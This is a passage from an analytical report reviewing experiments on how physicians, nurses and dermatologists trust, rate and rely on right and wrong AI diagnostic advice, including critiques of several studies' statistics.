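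Labelling the advice as AI rather than human moved physicians' ratings by 0.03 points (p = 0.771). The paper's discussion reports no convincing evidence of a preference either way, although its abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher. The label did seem to affect decisions. Without arrows, the odds that a doctor accepted the diagnosis were 2.1 times as high when it was labelled as AI. With arrows, the odds were only about 1.2 times as high in the same model, and neither specialty showed a significant effect of the label when analysed alone. The result is fragile, but it is the reverse of the first study's, in which the label changed ratings but not decisions.

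The arrows, by contrast, raised both the ratings and the share of diagnoses accepted. In the first study, the accuracy of the advice had also affected both. Across the two experiments, ratings and decisions changed together when the content of the advice changed, but only the ratings changed when the same advice was attributed to a different source.

Gaube and colleagues suspect that the wrong advice in the first study caused the lower ratings for AI, which disappeared in the second, since people forgive errors less readily in an AI than in a person. For correct advice without arrows, Dr. Johnson's average rating was almost the same in both studies (5.28 and 5.26), while CHEST-AI's was 4.96 in the first and 5.28 in the second. That fits their explanation, although the two studies recruited different doctors. Only the radiologists, who caught more of the errors, rated the AI significantly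 lower, which would also fit, but the difference between their reduction (0.53) and the other doctors' (0.22) could be chance. Because the cases came in random order, the explanation could be tested more directly. If errors were the cause, doctors should rate the AI's correct advice lower after their first case with wrong advice than before it.

The follow-up is also evidence against the explanation that doctors rated AI advice lower because that was the socially desirable answer. Doctors may have a reason to understate their regard for AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. But both X-ray studies were anonymous, and no doctor had to compare the AI with a colleague. The same pressure should have lowered the AI's ratings in the follow-up too, unless professional opinion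 had shifted in two years.

### Labels in other experiments

The gap between the ratings for AI and non-AI advice in the first study is typical in size. For correct advice, AI was rated 4.96 against 5.28, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when it carried an AI label.

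In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from an expert's, but 94% preferred whichever they believed an expert had written. Believing that advice came from AI may have lowered their opinion of it, or they may have assumed that advice they disliked came from AI. Gaube and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly assigning the labels.

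Other studies disagree about whether the named source of advice affects opinions or actions more. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the named source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found health advice, and about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it. By contrast, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a meta-analysis of consumer research, reports that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it. Unlike consumers deciding about their own lives, radiologists can check a diagnosis against the image.

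### Misled, or wrong anyway

The doctors in the 2021 experiment did not give their own answers before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR are impossible to calculate. Some of their errors may have had little to do with the advice. They did poorly on one of the eight cases even when the advice was correct, possibly because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule.

The advice must still have influenced the radiologists as a group, because their accuracy was 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice. The study counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct, whatever diagnosis the doctor gave instead, so doctors who ignored the advice should have been at least as accurate when it was wrong. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would agree with 80% of the right diagnoses and reject at least 80% of the wrong ones, because the doctor's own mistakes would not always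 match those in the advice.

Radiologists were right about 90% of the time with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of this 40-point gap came from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. If they would have scored 85% without advice, correct advice raised their accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by 35. If they would have scored 60%, correct advice raised it by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10.

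Later studies recorded clinicians' unaided answers. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they failed to use good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees read 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice marked on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did, though that balance depends partly on how often the AI is right. Participants found the marked advice more useful, and it reduced under-reliance, so changing the content of the advice again shifted opinion and behaviour in the same direction.

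### "Susceptible" on two cases

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and report that some physicians were consistently susceptible. But each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses, which is weak evidence of a trait. If every radiologist had been equally likely to accept wrong advice, at the group's rate of 50%, about 34 of the 138 would have accepted both by chance, and 38 actually did. Among the other doctors, about 49 would be expected by chance, and 53 actually did.

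The same applies to the doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses. Chance would produce about 35 radiologists and 18 others, and the actual numbers were 39 and 22. These counts are only weak evidence that some doctors are easier to mislead than others, and none of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience or attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' own account of the study, says that all physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice. That is a fair description of both specialties as groups, but 61 of the 265 doctors accepted neither wrong diagnosis. Identifying the doctors whom wrong advice reliably misleads would require giving each doctor many more cases with wrong advice.

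## Trust ratings when clinicians can see whether the AI was right

The doctors in the X-ray experiments never learned which advice had been wrong. Clinicians who use a system for months get some evidence of this, for example when a biopsy result arrives or a patient fails to recover. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists feedback on a system's performance among the influences on whether trust in the system matches its competence. It found such a match in only 11 of the 57 studies that measured trust.

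Two studies from 2026 gave clinicians evidence during the experiment about whether the AI was right. In one, they learned after every case whether it had been right. In the other, they saw only whether each patient recovered and had to work out what that implied about the AI.

### A verdict after every case

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read one of two series of 21 vignettes about common adult complaints. Every vignette came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were right in 10 cases and deliberately made wrong in 11, an accuracy of 47.6%. ChatGPT drafted the material using a 2010 medical textbook as its reference, and one physician reviewed it and settled the reference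 answers.

On a single screen, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The study's trust rating is the average of these three scores. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after submitting their decision and scores. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and otherwise lost 10.

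| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| AI wrong | 374 | 374 | 748 |
| Total | 942 | 486 | 1,428 |

Participants accepted 83.5% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They made the correct choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was therefore useful, but their calibration was poor, because they accepted 66% of the advice when only 48% of it was right.

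### How lower trust and frequent acceptance fit together

Participants rated their trust in wrong advice 0.77 points lower than their trust in right advice (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), after adjustment for the position of the vignette, its perceived difficulty and the participant's characteristics. This difference is about an eighth of the scale's range. Participants still accepted half of the wrong advice, which Choudhury and colleagues see as a possible gap between what people report and what they do.

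The two results are easy to reconcile because participants rate their trust on a scale but must either accept or reject the advice. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience and a fairly easy vignette in the first series, the statistical model estimates an average rating of 4.8 for right advice and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for wrong advice. People could plausibly accept about half of the advice that they rate, on average, at the midpoint.

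There may not even be a gap. Suppose every participant rated each accepted recommendation 5.2 and each rejected one 2.9, whether or not it was right. The averages would then be:

right advice: 0.835 × 5.2 + 0.165 × 2.9 = 4.8

wrong advice: 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 2.9 = 4.05

In this invented case, the difference is 0.77 points, as in the study, but nobody accepts advice they distrust. The average for wrong advice combines ratings of errors that convinced people and errors that didn't. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether each participant's trust was linked to their choices. Comparing the ratings of the 374 wrong recommendations that participants accepted with those of the 374 they rejected would show how closely their choices followed their trust.

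A rough calculation suggests that participants distinguished right from wrong advice better in their choices than in their trust ratings. Trust in right and wrong advice differed by 0.42 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve and everyone accepted advice rated above the same cut-off, a group that accepted 83.5% of right advice would have accepted about 71% of wrong advice. The participants accepted only 50%. They may have used the rating scale differently, which would make the ratings less precise without affecting the choices, and the adjustment for difficulty may have removed part of the difference in trust. Still, these figures give little reason to think that participants recognized the errors and accepted the advice anyway.

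Differences between patients may explain some of the 0.77-point difference in trust, as well as errors in the advice. Each vignette in this study had a fixed recommendation, so right and wrong advice came with different patients. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, wrong advice was assigned to cases at random.

### Trust over the 21 vignettes

Both series began with four right recommendations and then two wrong ones. In the first series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four right recommendations, then fell to 3.56 at the first wrong one. In the second series, it started at 4.80 and was 3.54 at the first wrong one. Participants gave these ratings before they learned whether the AI was right on that case, so they were reacting to the advice itself. Of the 68 participants, 28 still accepted the wrong advice.

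The two series then diverged. Over the whole sequence, trust in the first series fell by 0.056 points per vignette, or about 1.1 points in total, and the last rating averaged 3.21. Trust in the second series showed no trend, and the last rating averaged 4.32. Yet the AI's record got worse in both series, from four cases right out of four, to four out of six, and finally to 10 out of 21. If trust had followed that record, it should have declined in both.

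The study can't show why trust declined in only one series, because the two series had different vignettes and a different order of errors after the eighth case, and only the second had a 45-second time limit. Participants in the second series also happened to be more experienced: 25 of 34 had worked for over ten years, compared with 13 of 34 in the first.

The order of errors alone could matter. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and estimated its reliability after each verdict. The estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent verdict had a large effect. One model that the researchers tested, the delta rule, describes this kind of learning:

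new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

The latest result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.2, someone whose trust starts at 70% would reach 88% after four right recommendations, then fall to 56% after two wrong ones, although the aid would have been right 67% of the time. Under this rule, two series with the same number of errors can produce different levels of trust, depending on how recent the errors are.

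The verdicts did not clearly help participants tell right advice from wrong. Choudhury and colleagues found no clear change in the difference in trust between the two as the series went on. This is not surprising, because learning that the AI misdiagnosed one patient's cough is little help in judging its advice about the next patient's rash unless its errors have something in common. If they don't, people can learn from the verdicts only how often the AI is right. There was some sign that discrimination depended on the person instead. The drop in trust for wrong advice was 0.70 points larger among participants with more than ten years' experience, although this came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample.

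Each additional point of trust in one recommendation also predicted 0.27 points more trust in the next. This could mean that impressions carry over, or only that some people give higher ratings throughout. The analysis did not include whether the previous recommendation had been right, although participants had just been told. Every participant received this feedback, so there was no comparison group to show how trust would have changed without it.

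### Weak points in the measures

One of the three trust questions asks how likely the participant is to act on the recommendation. This measures intention to rely, so the trust rating already includes part of what the researchers want to compare it with. Answers to the three questions were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.87 and 0.96), and participants may hardly have distinguished between them.

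Participants chose whether to accept the advice before they answered the trust questions on the same screen. Choudhury and colleagues used this order so that thinking about trust would not influence the choice, but the choice could still influence the trust ratings, because someone who has just clicked "accept" may feel bound to report trusting the advice. The order and the shared screen should both make ratings and choices agree more than they otherwise would, so they can't explain a gap between the two, though they could hide one.

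In the series with a time limit, 50 choices were missing, and the researchers counted them as rejections. They reasoned that anyone who trusted the advice enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. Of the 50, 26 concerned right advice and 24 wrong advice. Leaving them out raises the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 51.7% and lowers the rejection of right advice from 16.5% to 13.1%. Nearly a quarter of the apparent under-reliance therefore consists of missing choices.

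The data could test the researchers' assumption, because participants answered the trust questions for every vignette, including the 50 without a choice. Counting those 50 as rejections is reasonable if their trust ratings resemble the ratings of rejected advice, but not if they resemble the ratings of accepted advice.

Participants reported that they were nurses or physicians, and the researchers did not check their licences. The panel company screened for duplicates and fraud but didn't disclose how many people it removed. The analysis excluded 45 of the 113 participants because they were ineligible or gave incomplete answers, but how many fell into each group is unknown. People without clinical training would probably accept more wrong advice, so any who posed as clinicians would make clinicians look worse than they are. The task was also unfamiliar to real nurses, who do not ordinarily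 make all the diagnoses in primary care. With only nine physicians, the study provides almost no evidence about physicians as a group.

As in the first X-ray experiment, participants did not give their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

### The same habits with a better AI

Of the 942 recommendations that participants accepted, 374 were wrong, or 39.7%. As in the invented lesion example, this share depends on the AI's accuracy, and here the researchers had made more than half of the advice wrong. The general formula is:

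share of accepted advice that is wrong = (1 − accuracy) × W ÷ [(1 − accuracy) × W + accuracy × R]

In the study, people accepted 50% of the AI's wrong advice (W) and 83.5% of its right advice (R). If they accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that is right 90% of the time, about 6% of the advice they accepted would be wrong (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.752)). The table gives the counts per 1,000 recommendations, with a third row in which people accept more of both right and wrong advice.

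| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of accepted advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 47.6% of the time, as in the study | 398 of 476 | 262 of 524 | 39.7% |
| AI right 90% of the time, same habits | 752 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 6.2% |
| AI right 90% of the time, R = 95% and W = 80% (invented) | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 8.6% |

The share of accepted AI advice that is wrong can be low. In the reader study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed each image themselves before seeing the AI's diagnosis. The two differed in 499 cases, and the clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of them. Only 16 of those 395 final diagnoses (4.1%) were wrong. The clinicians readily accepted advice that contradicted them, but the AI was right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

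The participants' habits shown in the second row of the table would lead to fewer correct choices if the AI were accurate enough. With the study's AI, participants chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with the 48% they would have got by accepting everything. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same habits would lower the share of correct choices from 90% to 80%, because in every 1,000 recommendations people would reject 148 right ones and only 50 wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy were above about 75%, people with these habits would do better to accept everything.

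But a better AI may change people's habits and raise W, because people check less when they rarely find errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), students and other volunteers chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an automated adviser, and learned after each of 120 decisions whether the advice had been right. Those whose adviser was 90% reliable trusted it more than those whose adviser was 65% reliable, and were also more likely to accept its wrong advice. Showing more of the adviser's reasoning did not prevent this.

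Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a larger share than when such cells were more common. This is only an analogy, since the students were looking for cancerous cells rather than wrong recommendations. The errors themselves would also be different. Choudhury and colleagues wrote theirs to be wrong, while the errors that remain in a highly accurate system could be subtler or more bizarre.

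Clinicians' reliance on the AI should also rise with its accuracy, though perhaps not by enough. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people relied more on systems that were more reliable, but less than the reliability warranted.

As long as people accept right advice at least as often as wrong advice, the share of accepted advice that is wrong cannot exceed the AI's error rate. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, that share lies between zero and 10%. Changes in how often people accept advice could therefore move the 6% up or down by several points, but couldn't bring it close to 39.7%.

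### Physicians who saw only whether patients recovered

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 people recruited as physicians through an online platform. Participants imagined treating an invented disease with a drug not yet proven to work. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

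The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues count the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating. That is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

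| | Highly sensitive: treated | Less sensitive: treated | Highly sensitive: rated effectiveness | Less sensitive: rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (drug works) | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 (drug does nothing) | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. In the first experiment, the average physician left 13 of the 30 imaginary "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about half of those 13 would have recovered because of the drug.

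Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been only in the first experiment. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the labels contained no information. These ratings had no measurable relation to behaviour. Physicians who called the AI unreliable favoured the "highly sensitive" patients about as much as those who called it reliable. But the question came last, so a physician who realised at the fortieth patient that the labels were uninformative could have followed them for most of the task and then rated them poorly. Vinas and colleagues dropped the question from the second experiment because the answers had predicted nothing in the first.

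Physicians gave the drug nearly identical effectiveness ratings in the two experiments, although it worked in only one. Some may have understood "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recover, which was 70% in both experiments and close to the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group. If so, physicians were right about that group and underrated the drug in the other. Whether "effectiveness" means that share or the improvement the drug causes, the two groups should have received the same rating.

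### Why the outcomes did not expose the labels

The physicians' decisions made the evidence hard to interpret. The next table shows what a physician who treated at the average rate would have seen, rounded to whole patients.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 20 of 30 |
| Experiment 1, less sensitive | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 15 of 30 |
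| Experiment 2, highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 21 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 21 of 30 |

In the first experiment, the physician followed the label and treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of them recovered, which seems to confirm the label. To discover that the label was wrong, the physician had to compare recoveries among only the treated patients, which were 19 out of 27 and 12 out of 17, or about 70% in each group.

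This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often and physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They may have counted the recoveries that followed treatment, 16 in one group and 8 in the other, without considering how many patients recovered untreated. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them (r = 0.57), which fits this explanation.

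The label itself also seems to affect the rating. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave members of the public a version of the task that did not attribute the labels to AI. When the drug worked, participants with an ample budget treated both groups about equally, so they saw balanced evidence. They still judged the drug more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients.

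The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI might have been sensible. How much 60 patients should have changed the physicians' minds depends on how confident they were in the AI at the start. Suppose that, if the AI's label is informative, treated patients recover 85% of the time in one group and 55% in the other. The actual results, 19 recoveries out of 27 and 12 out of 17, are then about 15 times as likely if the label is worthless. A physician who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 94% sure that the label is worthless. One who was initially 95% sure that the AI was right should still think it slightly more likely right than wrong.

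That defence is weaker for the drug in the second experiment, because the instructions had warned that its effectiveness was unproven, and about 18 of the 26 patients the average physician left untreated recovered.

### Verdicts compared with outcomes

People who get a verdict on whether the AI was right in each case can judge it by keeping a rough count. To learn about the AI from patient outcomes, they have to compare recovery rates across groups, and their own treatment decisions determine how many patients are in each group. The two studies can't show how much this difference matters, because they also differ in participants, tasks and the kind of error the AI made. Neither study compared groups with and without verdicts, since Choudhury and colleagues gave them to every group and Vinas and colleagues gave them to none.

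*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did make the comparison, in an experiment with students. The students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Students were randomly assigned either to learn the right answer after each conversation or not to. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a right answer that the student had been very confident about.

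| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the right answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students not told | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students relied far more on the model that had been right when they received feedback, but the model's record made no significant difference without it. Students did show some awareness of the record even without feedback. In a similar experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students rated the consistently wrong model as wrong more often than the consistently right one, yet the two models persuaded them about equally often in the last conversation (89% and 90%). *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar pattern among radiographers and radiography students, whose trust in an imperfect AI fell after they saw its output, although they tended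 to follow its diagnoses.

Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but made them more likely to accept the first error of a model with a good one. In the fifth conversation the model was always wrong, so every student it persuaded gave up a right answer. Among students whose model had been right four times, 67% of those who knew this gave up their answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. A clinical AI that is right nine times in ten would also build up a good record, and its users would see that it was right far more often than they would see that it was wrong.

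## Dermatologists' general trust and their use of right and wrong advice

Feedback can change how much people trust a system overall, but people who trust it more may not use its advice better. To test that, researchers need each clinician's rating of the system and their answers before and after the advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, collected these from 223 dermatologists. Experts are rare in this kind of research; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review tested novices.

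### Two judgements on each of 24 lesions

Most participants responded to a single email sent to members of the German dermatologists' professional association in the summer of 2023. They were unpaid and averaged 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. Each saw 24 images of skin lesions without patient history and judged each lesion by placing a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malign"). A simulated AI recommendation then appeared on a second slider, always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale. Participants could then revise their judgement.

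The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions. Participants got no feedback during the task. A judgement counted as correct if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so any judgement from 41 to 60 counted as wrong.

Participants also rated their agreement with five statements about the whole system, such as "I believe in the system", on a five-point scale. At the end of the task they saw a summary of which recommendations had been right, but the paper does not make clear whether they saw it before or after answering the trust questions. If they saw it before, their ratings partly reflect errors they had not noticed while deciding.

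### The eight patterns

With 223 participants and 24 lesions, there were 5,352 decisions:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Right throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Gave up a right answer that the AI supported |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Corrected after right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Not corrected by right advice |
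| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Wrong throughout |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Found the right answer despite wrong advice |

The paper calls the 139 corrections "beneficial overreliance", a label from earlier work. In this report's terms, they are appropriate reliance because the advice was right.

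When dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.0%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%.

Dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases before the AI's advice and 64.9% after it, a net gain of 54 right answers. The AI was right in 79% of cases. Dermatologists missed most of the available benefit because they left 1,245 errors uncorrected. They gave up only 82 right answers after wrong advice.

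These counts also show that a simple two-by-two table can be misleading about how well dermatologists tell right advice from wrong. If every wrong answer counts as a match with wrong advice, their final answers matched the AI in 70.5% of cases when it was right and 56.1% when it was wrong, a difference of 14 points. But their first answers, given before they saw the advice, already matched it in 67.3% and 49.0% of cases, a difference of 18 points. The apparent discrimination came from what dermatologists knew about the lesions, and the advice slightly reduced it.

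### Why a high RSR is not discernment

A dermatologist could reach an RSR of 100% by ignoring the AI completely. One who switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, would have a RAIR of *s* and an RSR of 1 − *s*. These add up to 100%, so only a higher total is evidence that a dermatologist can tell right advice from wrong.

For these dermatologists the total was 95.6%. They corrected 10.0% of their errors after right advice but gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice, so their RSR was 85.6%. If they had switched at random at their overall rate of 221 in 1,953, their RSR would have been slightly higher, at 88.7%.

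This doesn't prove that the dermatologists were worse than chance at judging advice. Only five lesions came with wrong advice, and these seem to have been harder, since first answers were right in 51% of those cases and 67% of the others. Küper and colleagues chose the five at random and acknowledge that differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

They nevertheless conclude that dermatologists could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent. They base this on the weight of advice, which was higher for right advice than for wrong advice (t = 4.2), although both averages round to 0.1. This measure includes cases where the AI agreed with the dermatologist's first answer. For example, a dermatologist who starts at 70, sees 80 and moves to 75 gives the advice a weight of 0.5 without changing the diagnosis. Right advice agreed with the first answer in 67% of cases and wrong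 advice in at most 49%. If people move more readily towards advice that supports them, right advice will get more weight even when nobody can tell that it is right.

### Trust and the readiness to accept advice

The study's central result concerns differences between dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they adopted more of its right advice and resisted less of its wrong advice. The regression slopes are 5 percentage points of RAIR and 7 points of RSR for each point on the trust scale. (The paper prints the RSR slope as positive, but its test statistic is negative and the text describes a negative influence.)

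If dermatologists with more trust had been better at sorting advice, they would have adopted more right advice without also adopting more wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to say yes, makes the difference clearer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person's own answer and the AI's disagree. They calculate:

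d′ = z(share of right advice adopted) − z(share of wrong advice adopted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice adopted) + z(share of wrong advice adopted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to accept advice of any kind. Applying the published slopes to the overall rates for the dermatologists gives a rough picture of what changes with trust:

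| Trust in the system | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point below average | 5% | 7% | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 10% | 14% | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| One point above average | 15% | 21% | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Dermatologists' reluctance to accept advice falls steadily as their trust rises, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changes. The slopes are rounded and uncertain, so this ability may change slightly, but there is no sign that it improves. Trust in this study seems to be a general readiness to accept advice.

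That readiness would still have helped these dermatologists, because the AI was right in 71% of the cases where it could either correct an error or lead them away from a right answer. If every dermatologist had trusted AI one point more and behaved as the slopes predict, they would have corrected about 69 more errors and abandoned about 40 more right answers, raising accuracy by about half a percentage point. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust could have lowered accuracy.

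People are often reluctant to accept advice, but these dermatologists were unusually reluctant. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, two of them from dermatologists judging skin lesions. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, people switched in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their answers in 80% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people in those experiments were somewhat better at choosing when to switch, and more willing to switch, than the dermatologists discussed above.

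### How strong the link is

The paper overstates the link between trust and reliance. It reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR and 21% of the variance in RSR. Its own F values, from the tests of whether trust predicted each measure, imply much less. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained is:

R² = F ÷ (F + residual degrees of freedom)

With 223 participants, there are 221 residual degrees of freedom. Trust therefore explained 5.9% of the variance in RAIR (F = 13.9) and 4.4% of the variance in RSR (F = 10.2). If trust had explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR, F would have been about 70.

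The published percentages are probably unsquared correlations. The square roots of 5.9% and 4.4% are 0.24 and 0.21, which match the reported percentages written as decimals. For the weight of advice, the paper gives 5.8%, which agrees with its F value of 13.6. But the discussion repeats the higher figure, stating that trust explained up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance behaviour.

The paper contains a similar mistake in the effect of the advice on accuracy. It reports a Cohen's d of 4.5, which would be enormous, but 4.5 is the standard deviation of the change, in percentage points. Cohen's d is the average change divided by that standard deviation, so the average gain of 1 point gives a d of about 0.22, which is small.

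The link is therefore weak, though stronger than the one Nagendran and colleagues found among intensive care doctors, which was less than 1%. It may also be stronger than 4% to 6% suggests, because noisy measures make any real relationship look weaker. Each dermatologist had an average of only 2.6 cases in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, so changing their mind once could move their RSR by about 40 points. RAIR was based on an average of 6.2 cases. Giving each dermatologist more cases would show how much the noise weakens the measured link.

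### Answers in the middle of the scale

Counting every answer from 41 to 60 as wrong affects nearly all these figures. The same change of answer can count as following the AI when its advice is wrong but not when it is right. For example, a dermatologist might rate a lesion at 70, see an AI recommendation of 20 and move to 55. If the lesion is malignant, this counts as giving up a right answer after wrong advice, but if it is benign, it counts as failing to correct an error after right advice.

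A 10-point move from 70 is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but correcting a wrong answer takes a 30-point move. This could explain why wrong advice appeared more persuasive than right advice.

The rule can also have the opposite effect when the dermatologist starts out undecided. A dermatologist who rates a malignant lesion at 55, sees a recommendation of 80 and moves to 62 is scored as having corrected an error by moving 7 points. If the recommendation is 20 and the same dermatologist moves to 25, both the initial and final ratings count as wrong. RSR therefore leaves the case out, although the AI's advice led an undecided dermatologist to a wrong answer.

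It's impossible to say which effect was larger without knowing how many answers fell in the middle. Küper and colleagues chose the rule because one of their earlier studies suggested that people use the middle of the scale when they are uncertain. Putting undecided answers in a separate category would record that uncertainty without counting it as an error. With slider data on deepfake videos, Berger and colleagues randomly assigned answers to one side or the other only when they fell at the exact midpoint. The dermatologists' data are in a public repository, so anyone could test whether the results hold under a different rule.

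Küper and colleagues treated first answers in the outer fifths of the scale as confident, and found that more confident dermatologists had a higher RSR. The scoring explains some of this, because a right answer of 95 has to fall 35 points before it counts as lost, while a right answer of 65 has to fall only 5. Confidence did not measurably change the relationship between trust and reliance.

### One rating for 24 cases

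The five trust statements come from *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, which divides trust into ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Küper and colleagues used only the global trust part, which gives each dermatologist one score. This score can show whether those who trust the system more also accept more of its advice.

A single score can't show whether a dermatologist trusted the system less on the five lesions it got wrong. Suppose two dermatologists both rate it 3 out of 5. One may have trusted all the right recommendations and doubted the wrong ones, while the other may have trusted every recommendation moderately. To distinguish them, researchers would need a trust rating for each case, as in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues. The dermatologists' decisions provide some of that information, but they also depend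 on how sure each dermatologist was of their own answer.

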